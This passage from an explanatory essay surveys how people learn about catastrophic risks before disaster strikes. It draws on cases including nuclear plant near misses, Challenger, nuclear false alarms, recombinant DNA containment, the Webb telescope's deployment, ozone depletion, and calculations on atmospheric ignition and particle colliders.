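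Risk scoring might not have helped. The precursor programme did not exist in 1977, and when analysts later scored that September's event at Davis-Besse, they gave it 1 in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor. Four of the other seven significant precursors that year scored higher, including a December event at Davis-Besse that scored thirty times as high. A regulator working down the list in order of risk would have been late to reach the September event and its main lesson, that trained operators relying on a standard instrument could do exactly the wrong thing.

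### What a useful warning requires

Kelly and Dunn had recognised what had nearly happened and had an instruction to propose, but neither could send it to the plants. To be useful, a warning has to reach someone with that authority, and someone has to be responsible for resolving objections by a fixed date. The concern about overfilling was reasonable, but it became dangerous because the existing instructions stayed in force while nobody answered it.

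The recipients also have to understand what to do differently. If Babcock & Wilcox had told its customers only that a valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, they might have inspected their valves and still misread the pressurizer. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Florida, after a power failure disabled about 70 per cent of one set of instruments. The operators kept the emergency pumps running because they had too little information to justify turning them off, which the NRC calls the correct decision. This suggests that operators had learned the lesson by then, but only after the accident that destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

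The NRC circulated the lesson of Duane Arnold much more deliberately. It held a public webinar with the industry and sent plants an information notice, *IN 2021-03* (2021), explaining the main conclusions of the risk analysis. An information notice does not require plants to change anything, so somebody still has to check whether they have acted. In its review of 2015 to 2024, the NRC found that inspection findings with a large effect on risk were most likely to involve inadequate procedures or ineffective programmes for correcting known faults.

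### When an escape looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. In the third, it was facing the wrong way and was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

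In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and were told there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe dust storm. Driving through such a storm carried a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. About 75 per cent of those who were also told that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those who were not told this.

Some of that difference could be reasonable. A participant who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 40 or 10 per cent should, after hearing of three safe drives, see a 77 per cent chance that it was 10, since 0.9³ is much larger than 0.6³. But participants were told that the risk was 40 per cent, and Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimate of the odds. In later work on hurricanes, they and Matthew Cronin found that the effect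 of a near miss depended on how it was described. People who heard that a storm had done no damage became less inclined to buy insurance, while those who heard about a tree that had almost caused serious harm became more inclined.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern among experts over several years. Rubber rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and tests supported this calculation. When later flights returned with damage within that limit, engineers and managers took it as confirmation that they understood the problem. Vaughan called this process the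 normalization of deviance.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because they feared the very cold weather forecast would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, partly because a ring had also let gas past on a warm day, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

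The evidence was stronger than it looked that evening, but people could see this only by including the flights without damage. NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. The rings were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures below 66°F, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.4 per cent (35 in 8,855). Near misses are therefore most informative when people compare them with ordinary successes.

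In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers followed the agency's rules and recorded their reasons at every step, while the level of damage they accepted grew a little at a time. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. This makes the problem harder to prevent, since punishing rule-breakers would not have stopped it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, gave a simpler test. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". Engineers can apply that test by writing down before a flight which results would make them stop, so that repeated near misses do not gradually change the standard.

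### False alarms of nuclear war

No country has yet launched a nuclear attack because of a false alarm, but several warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. The air force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

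On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

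In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the American military learned from such events. He found that an error much like the one in 1979 had occurred on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported a missile heading for Florida, and their superiors learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded. After the 1979 alarm, the military moved such tests to a separate facility, but within seven months a faulty computer chip had caused more false warnings.

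Sagan argued that secrecy, fear of blame and concern for an organisation's reputation had limited what people learned. Officers could also treat each false alarm as proof that the safeguards worked, since somebody had always caught the mistake. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, defends a version of that view in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), arguing that most famous incidents came nowhere near nuclear war. Both interpretations fit the outcomes, so the disagreement is about how likely the safeguards were to fail.

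Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett applied something like precursor analysis to this problem in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018). They set out 14 scenarios in which a nuclear war could begin, broke each into steps, and collected 60 historical incidents that had completed some of those steps. They did not calculate an overall probability. For false alarms alone, the basic relation is

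annual rate of war = (serious alarms per year) × (probability that an alarm leads to war)

Historians can estimate how often serious alarms occur, though secrecy means that some are probably missing from the count. The chance that an alarm causes a war is much harder to estimate. If a serious alarm occurs once every twenty years and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a war, the risk over a century is about 0.05 per cent. With a 1 in 100 chance it is about 5 per cent, and with a 1 in 10 chance it is about 39 per cent. Historians can't tell from the record which of these is closest to the truth. Even after ten serious alarms and no war, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of war per alarm would be 26 per cent.

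Reactor analysts can fill such gaps with data on pumps and valves that have started or failed thousands of times. Nobody has comparable data on how leaders behave when they have a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Petrov's decision is a single case, and another officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack. For that report to lead to a nuclear strike, his superiors would have had to believe him and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch.

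The safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently, because a political crisis would weaken all of them at once. Suppose that three safeguards each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing in peacetime and a 1 in 2 chance in a crisis. If an alarm leads to war only when all three fail, the probability is 1 in 1,000 in peacetime and 1 in 8 in a crisis. If one alarm in twenty comes during a crisis, the average probability is about 1 in 140, and crises contribute 87 per cent of it. A long series of alarms that officers calmly dismissed in peacetime would be very weak evidence about the risk in a crisis.

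Governments can reduce the risk from false alarms without knowing how likely each one is to lead to war. Halving the number of false alarms of every kind halves that risk, whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Governments can also give leaders more time to check a warning, for example by basing weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, so that nobody has to launch before the facts are clear.

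## Keeping early failures small enough to survive

People can't plan near misses, and a technology that hasn't been used yet has had none. They can still learn about its dangers from a survivable test, a trial arranged so that its worst plausible failure leaves them able to continue. For example, engineers at Farnborough burst a Comet cabin in a tank of water. They lost one cabin and learned how an airliner could break up in flight.

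### Four ways to limit a failure

Testing parts separately can keep a failure small enough to survive. If a rocket engine explodes on a test stand, the explosion destroys the engine and perhaps the stand, while the same explosion in flight destroys the whole rocket. But these tests don't show how the parts affect each other, such as when vibration passes from the engine to a fuel line.

In a small-scale test, engineers run all the parts together in a smaller version of the system. Nuclear engineers did this when they let water boil in small experimental reactors. The results are useful only if the full-sized system behaves the same way.

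Testing inside containment puts a barrier between a failure and everyone outside. This lets a laboratory study a dangerous virus at full strength, as long as the barrier holds.

People can also increase exposure in stages, starting with a few users and adding more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial with 100 patients has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, one with 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and one with 10,000 is almost certain to reveal it. A company that ran all three and then stopped would have harmed about 11 people, compared with 10,000 if it had sold the drug to ten million people at once. Staging works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins, so it would have done little against slow harms such as those of DDT and leaded petrol.

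### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists combined all four methods in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The National Academies' *Safety Regulations* reports that some scientists feared the altered bacteria might infect people and cause cancer. Bacteria multiply, so closing the laboratory would not have undone an escape. Berg cancelled the experiment.

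In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. The committee asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee on the risks, and called for an international meeting of researchers to discuss them. Scientists observed the pause voluntarily. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. After four days, the participants agreed to continue the pause on the most dangerous experiments and to allow the rest under safety rules.

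The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. It banned six kinds of experiment, though it could make exceptions:

- growing more than ten litres of altered organisms
- deliberately releasing them into the environment
- using DNA from certain dangerous microbes
- using genes for toxins that affect vertebrates
- creating certain plant diseases
- giving drug resistance to organisms that cause disease

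The NIH graded all other experiments by their possible danger and required stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. Laboratories doing the most dangerous permitted experiments needed air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. Researchers also had to use biological containment, which meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They mostly used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that geneticists had kept for decades, and for riskier work they needed strains that tests had shown to be too weak to live elsewhere. The two kinds of barrier would tend to fail for different reasons, since a broken air filter does not make a weakened bacterium better able to survive outside the laboratory.

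### Testing the worst case

An epidemic could start only if altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, spread to other people and made them ill. Researchers could study each of these steps separately.

To test whether K-12 bacteria could survive in the human gut, researchers fed volunteers up to ten billion of them. Morone and Woodhouse report that all the bacteria died within a few days. Another study followed 64 people who worked with K-12 for two years, using only ordinary precautions, and never found the strain in their stools. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 64 people rules out only a risk above about 5 per cent per person, so this study would have been weak evidence on its own. Infectious disease experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 does not establish itself in the human gut. They added that antibiotics, starvation or an unusual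 diet might change this, and asked for more experiments.

The evidence on spread came from a study of almost 4,000 infections that people had caught in laboratories. Only two involved *E. coli* of any kind, and neither patient infected anyone else. People usually need to swallow a large number of the bacteria to develop an intestinal illness, normally from badly contaminated food or water. A smaller number is enough to cause disease outside the gut.

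To find out whether altered bacteria could cause disease, researchers tried to make a dangerous organism. In his memoir, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH at the time, calls this the polyoma experiment, after the mouse virus whose DNA they put into *E. coli*. When they gave the bacteria to mice, only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, much less often than the virus itself did. In a related experiment, hamsters developed no tumours under normal conditions, but did when the bacteria carried two copies of the virus's DNA.

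Most biologists concluded that putting a virus's DNA into the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was safer than handling the virus itself. In 1978, 27 scientists, most of them virologists, reached the same view at a meeting in Ascot, England. Based on their calculations, other researchers expected little or no effect even if bacteria engineered to make insulin escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's gut and produced as much insulin as they could.

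The NIH relaxed its rules as these results came in. In 1978 it lowered the biological containment required for K-12 to the minimum, and in 1981 it exempted most K-12 experiments. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment outright. In 1977 Congress had considered sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none reached a floor vote.

Exposure outside the laboratory increased more slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) dates wider concern about ecological effects to 1982, when researchers proposed a field test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge delayed such a test in 1984. Feeding studies with K-12 could not show how a different bacterium would behave in a field, so field tests needed new evidence.

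### Five strategies for averting catastrophe

Morone and Woodhouse identified five strategies in the cases they studied: regulators protect against the worst outcomes, err on the side of caution, test the risks, learn from experience and set priorities.

Protection comes first because people do not yet know how likely the worst outcome is. Regulators can ban an activity, limit how much of it takes place, contain its failures, stop errors from leading to accidents, or reduce the harm after an accident. A ban is safest but often impractical, and reducing the harm afterwards is rarely enough, so most protection combines several methods.

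How cautiously society handles a risk depends partly on who has the burden of proof. In the mid-1970s, researchers who wanted to use recombinant DNA had to show that an experiment was safe enough. People who burned fossil fuels didn't have to show that the fuels were safe, so scientists who warned of climate change had to show that they were dangerous.

Testing and experience then reduce the uncertainty, but nobody can examine every possible danger at once. American regulators gave priority to chemicals that companies made in large amounts, that resembled known causes of cancer or that reached many people. The NIH started with the worst outcomes anyone had suggested and with K-12, the organism most laboratories used. As regulators learn more, they can strengthen or relax the original precautions.

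Morone and Woodhouse thought that recombinant DNA came closest to this complete system because its dangers were unusually easy to contain and test. Nuclear regulators had also relied on containment at first. But as reactors grew, engineers could no longer guarantee that a containment building would survive a meltdown, so regulators had to concentrate on preventing meltdowns, which meant anticipating their possible causes. In 1975 a study directed by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of the worst plausible accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. Experts were still arguing about the study ten years later, partly because they had no direct way to check such a figure, whereas biologists who disagreed about K-12 could test it by feeding it to mice.

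### Whether biologists relaxed too soon

Some critics thought biologists had stopped worrying because regulation threatened their own work. Scientists had discussed the risks openly while they controlled the response, but united to defend their work when Congress began to consider laws. The NIH funded and regulated the research, so scientists who wanted grants had a reason not to antagonise it. Representatives of public interest groups joined its advisory committee only after a government decision in 1978, when the controversy was already fading.

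Morone and Woodhouse accepted that self-interest probably had some influence but did not think it could explain the outcome. Scientists can also advance their careers by proving their colleagues wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission both funded and regulated nuclear power, yet experts continued to disagree publicly about reactors.

Critics also objected to how biologists interpreted the experiments. The one combination that made mice ill had given the virus a new route of infection, and the hamster results showed that an unlikely arrangement of DNA could cause tumours. These results ruled out the claim that altered bacteria could never cause disease, though they did not show that K-12 was likely to start an epidemic.

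Morone and Woodhouse granted that the NIH could have tested more thoroughly, involved non-scientists earlier and relaxed its guidelines more slowly. A commentary from the time, held by the National Library of Medicine, called the guidelines "the model of a responsible approach to a dangerous technology".

Biologists have used K-12 routinely ever since without a known outbreak, which supports the decision about it. This record is much weaker evidence about research on organisms that can survive outside the laboratory, such as viruses altered to spread more easily, or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). K-12 was reassuring mainly because it survives poorly outside the laboratory, and containing a hardier organism would depend much more on the laboratory's walls and procedures.

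### A telescope beyond repair

Engineers sometimes build a machine that must work the first time, though they can test most of its parts beforehand. The James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's successor to Hubble, operates about a million miles from Earth. Astronauts corrected Hubble's faulty optics in orbit in 1993, but no crew could reach Webb. Webb was also too large to fit inside a rocket without being folded, so it had to unfold itself in space. Its sunshield, made of five layers of thin plastic film, each the size of a tennis court, keeps the instruments cold enough to detect faint infrared light.

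In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022) counted 344 single points of failure on the telescope, which are items with no backup whose failure could end the mission. Of these, 178 were release devices, which had to let go of something on command. If any of the 107 devices that pinned down the sunshield had stuck, the shield might not have opened.

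For a 99 per cent chance that 344 essential parts all work, each can have only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of failing, assuming they fail independently. Kalia and colleagues estimated, on conservative assumptions, that each release device had a probability of between 0.9994 and 0.9996 of working. If the devices failed independently, the chance that all 178 would work was between 90 and 93 per cent (0.9994¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.90 and 0.9996¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.93). A shared mistake in making or installing the devices could have caused several to fail together.

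Engineers could not test the whole telescope in space conditions, so they tested its parts and practised unfolding the sunshield on the ground. The shield tore and snagged during these tests, so they repaired it and took steps to prevent further snags. In a report published by NASA (2018), the project's independent review board described spaceflight as a "one strike and you're out business", in which one undetected mistake can ruin the work of hundreds of people.

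Several mistakes had already come close to that. Technicians at Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, cleaned valves in the propulsion system with a solvent that damaged them, because nobody had asked the supplier whether it was safe. Another technician connected test wiring incorrectly and sent too much voltage into sensors. An inspector should have caught the error but took the technician's word that the wiring was right.

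Engineers had also worried that fasteners on the sunshield's covers might snag the thin film, so they tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts. As a result, the nuts' locking mechanism could not grip. When the team exposed the spacecraft to the noise of a simulated launch, fasteners came loose and fell into the lower part of the spacecraft.

These faults were expensive, but people could repair them because the telescope was still on the ground. Kalia and colleagues estimated that human errors added $600 million and 18 months to the project. The board expected the launch delay from October 2018 to March 2021 to cost about $1 billion. In 2011 the project's estimated cost was already almost nine times the 1999 projection, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors. In GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), the estimate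 was about $9.7 billion, and the launch was 88 months later than NASA had planned in 2009.

NASA and Northrop Grumman changed their working practices as well as the hardware. They rewrote procedures, rewarded workers who stopped a task that looked wrong, and had specialists check about 600 points on the telescope at the launch site. In late 2019 one of the release devices failed in testing, and the supplier redesigned it. The supplier's original reliability figures used no data from tests or service.

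Controllers could also pause the sunshield's deployment between steps, which they can't do with a Mars landing. The telescope would remain stable during a pause, so they could investigate a problem on the ground before sending the next command. The board asked NASA to improve its simulators for these investigations.

Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and all its mechanisms had worked by 12 January 2022. About 20,000 people had worked on the project over almost two decades, according to *The James Webb telescope had 344 'single point failures' before launch* (Shapiro, 2022). Kalia and colleagues, who include engineers responsible for the extra checks, give those checks much of the credit. One success cannot show how much the checks helped, since a telescope with a 90 per cent chance of working without them would probably have worked anyway. The ground tests are better evidence because they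 exposed particular faults that people then fixed.

Losing Webb would have ended the mission, as losing the Mars Climate Orbiter did, but NASA could have built another telescope if Congress had been willing to pay. Webb's engineers also knew fairly precisely what each part had to do, which made it easier to decide what to test.

### What small tests miss

Even a large and expensive test may reveal little if a system can fail in many ways. Morone and Woodhouse considered whether engineers should deliberately melt down a full-sized reactor in a remote place. They thought the release of radiation was a serious objection, but they saw a bigger problem in the many courses a meltdown can follow. If there were 100 important courses, five meltdowns would show at most five of them. Engineers can still learn about particular stages of an accident. In July 1985 researchers in Idaho deliberately let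 a small reactor lose its coolant, which helped them understand the radioactive material that such accidents release.

Some hazards disappear when people make a system smaller. A small lump of enriched uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface, but a large enough lump can. A damp haystack can catch fire by itself for a similar reason. Doubling its width, length and height gives it eight times as much hay to produce heat but only four times as much surface to lose it through, so a small stack may stay cool while a large one burns. Full-scale tests can also have unexpected results, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force.

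Researchers can test parts of a theory about the atmosphere even though they can't build a small copy that behaves like the original. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that fluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere. They predicted that ultraviolet light there would break the gases apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from that light. Researchers sent up balloons and found the gases in the predicted amounts, which decreased with height, as expected if the light was destroying them. Others confirmed in laboratories that ultraviolet light released the chlorine.

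Measuring the damage directly was much harder. Ozone levels can vary by up to 25 per cent from day to day, so most scientists thought they could not detect human damage until about 5 per cent of the ozone had gone. The United States banned most fluorocarbon sprays in 1978 without waiting for that evidence. In 1985 British researchers reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The earlier models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which make chlorine much more destructive in the polar cold. Tests had correctly supported each step of Molina and Rowland's theory, but people learned how much ozone the combined processes could destroy only by observing the loss.

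In 1987, countries agreed to limit the gases that deplete ozone, and ozone levels have since begun to recover. People could correct the error of releasing these gases because the damage was reversible and countries acted before it spread much further. Tests on parts of the climate can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but not how ice, oceans and forests will respond to each other over centuries.

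### Recovering from a large failure

When people cannot make a failure smaller, they may still be able to make the person or organization learning from it more likely to survive. A company that keeps its only copy of its records on one computer could go out of business if the computer fails. If it had a copy in another building, it might lose a day's work to the same failure, and it could find out what went wrong.

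Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply this reasoning to humanity. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a particular risk is

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the catastrophe happens, *g* is the probability that it becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. With invented values of 10 per cent for *c*, 20 per cent for *g* and 5 per cent for *e*, the probability of extinction is 0.1 per cent.

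Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how easily each can be halved. In the example, cutting *e* from 5 to 2.5 per cent halves the total risk, but cutting *c* by the same 2.5 percentage points, from 10 to 7.5 per cent, reduces it by only a quarter. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, and little could be done to contain it, so they recommend spending money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies. For many other risks, the cheapest improvements to one layer soon run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

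Resilience matters most to learning because people can learn from a catastrophe only if some of them survive it. Some people already live in isolated places, serve on submarines or have several years of stored food. The philosopher Karim Jebari has suggested adding permanently staffed underground refuges. The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubts that new shelters would help much, since isolated communities, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. Refuges would also offer less protection against people or machines that searched for survivors.

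The formula covers extinction but not a collapse from which survivors never recover. Suppose another 20 per cent of the global catastrophes in the example left survivors who could never rebuild civilisation. The probability of an existential catastrophe would then be 0.5 per cent, five times the probability of extinction alone. To recover, survivors need seeds, tools, technical knowledge and enough people to use them, as well as food for the first winter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the chance of permanent collapse as an important open question.

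They also acknowledge that they did not model how the layers affect each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. A regional war could weaken all three layers by making countries less willing to cooperate, even if the war itself could not cause extinction.

People can test some recovery measures before they need them, while a failure would still be survivable. A group could live in a sealed refuge for a year, or farmers could try to grow crops with very little sunlight. If the air system failed or the crops died, the participants could open the door or buy food, then improve the design. The refuge trial could show that a refuge can keep its occupants alive, but not that they could rebuild an economy after everyone outside had died.

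## Calculating the danger before the first trial

Some dangers have no survivable test. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, nobody could discover this by experiment and then build a safer bomb. The only way to learn about such a danger in advance is to calculate it.

The calculation still depends on experiments, but safe ones. Physicists can measure how often two nuclei react and how quickly a hot gas loses energy, then use theory to combine the results into a prediction about something nobody has tried. The prediction doesn't have to be exact. If the disaster is still impossible when they assume the worst about every uncertain quantity, the trial is safe.

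### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released could heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with the physicist Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, did a quick calculation. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

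The best-known version of the calculation is a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. The reasoning before the test was probably similar. The three compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. In simplified form, the gain per second in each cubic metre is

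gain = ½ n² σ v Q

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic metre, *v* is their average speed relative to each other, and *Q* is the energy from each reaction. The cross section σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another.

Most of the energy loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. If it is above 1, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it.

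*(Don’t fear) the strangelet*, a 2026 forum essay that reworks the calculation, points out that in the simplest version energy gain and loss both rise with the square of the density and the square root of the temperature, so their ratio, the safety factor, is the same at any density or temperature. In reality, the safety factor is very large at lower temperatures, because nuclei repel each other too strongly to fuse often. It falls at higher temperatures, because the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than the simple version assumes.

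Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every collision with enough energy caused a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they expected from any common reaction. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor, which is the energy the air would lose divided by the energy fusion would add, never fell below about 1.6.

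The margin of 1.6 is small, but it applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees, and the explosions heated air to only a few million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a region about 57 metres in radius, because the fast particles from each reaction would escape a smaller region before they could heat it. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take about as much energy as fissioning 1,500 tonnes of uranium with perfect efficiency, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram of plutonium.

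In a much larger hot region, the X-rays could not escape, but the radiation would then hold most of the energy. Even if all the nitrogen fused, the region would reach only about 17 million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen to keep fusing.

The three physicists mentioned a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself, and they called for more work because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that the experimenters were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

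The 2026 essay repeats the calculation with help from an AI model and finds that one of the report's graphs does not match the report's equation for the electron temperature. Correcting the error makes the safety factor larger. If this informal check by one person is right, a famous safety calculation has contained a mistake for eighty years.

In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Her article may have helped the fear persist, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, because the energy balance shows that the reaction dies out if the assumptions are right but gives no probability that they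 are wrong.

### A bomb that exceeded its prediction

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected it to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, with 6 million as the best estimate, but the actual figure was 15 million. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

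The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and thought lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and made the explosion much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to distinguish three ways a calculation can fail. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation itself may contain a mistake. At Castle Bravo the designers understood the nuclear physics well enough, but their model left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old is closer to a failure of theory. He calculated how long the planet had taken to cool, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces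 heat inside it.

The atmospheric calculation had much more room for error than the Castle Bravo yield estimate, so the failure of that estimate does not show that the atmospheric calculation was equally unreliable. The bomb's designers needed an accurate estimate of the energy it would release, and leaving out one reaction was enough to make them wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and at the temperatures bombs produce, the losses were thousands of times greater. An error the size of Castle Bravo's would have used up little of that margin. But pessimistic values for known reactions do not protect against an unknown reaction with a much larger effect.

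### What cosmic rays show about colliders

Particle colliders drive two beams of particles into each other at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth.

They considered three mechanisms. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a collision might trigger a change to a lower one, which would spread at the speed of light and make the universe uninhabitable. A collision might also create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, although Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.

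Physicists replied that nature had already run the experiment. Fast particles from space, called cosmic rays, constantly strike the Earth and other bodies. If a proton with energy *E* hits a stationary proton, the energy available to create new particles is about

√(2 × E × mc²)

where mc², the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is about 0.94 billion electronvolts. By this formula, a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts makes about 14 trillion electronvolts available, which matches the energy the LHC was designed to reach. Some cosmic rays have a thousand times as much energy. In their report for CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) noted that such particles have been hitting the Earth for billions of years.

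The Earth's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment is weaker evidence about slow collision products than about fast ones. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a new particle could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

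In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to repair the argument for strangelets. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, and calculated how many of the resulting strangelets would slow down and end up inside stars. Dangerous strangelets would make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. From this they calculated that the risk from RHIC was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

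The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this limit was not very reassuring. Over ten years it allows a risk of up to 2 in 100 million, which, with six billion people on Earth, is equivalent to 120 expected deaths. Many physicists had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower, but Kent was criticizing people who treated the limit as sufficient by itself. He also thought that physicists and administrators should not decide alone what risk was acceptable, since everyone else would bear it too. Ord and colleagues add that Kent found mistakes in how different versions of the analysis stated the probabilities.

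The argument from survival had another gap, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They based their own estimate on when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year. The estimate depends on a model of when planets form and on disputed reasoning about observers.

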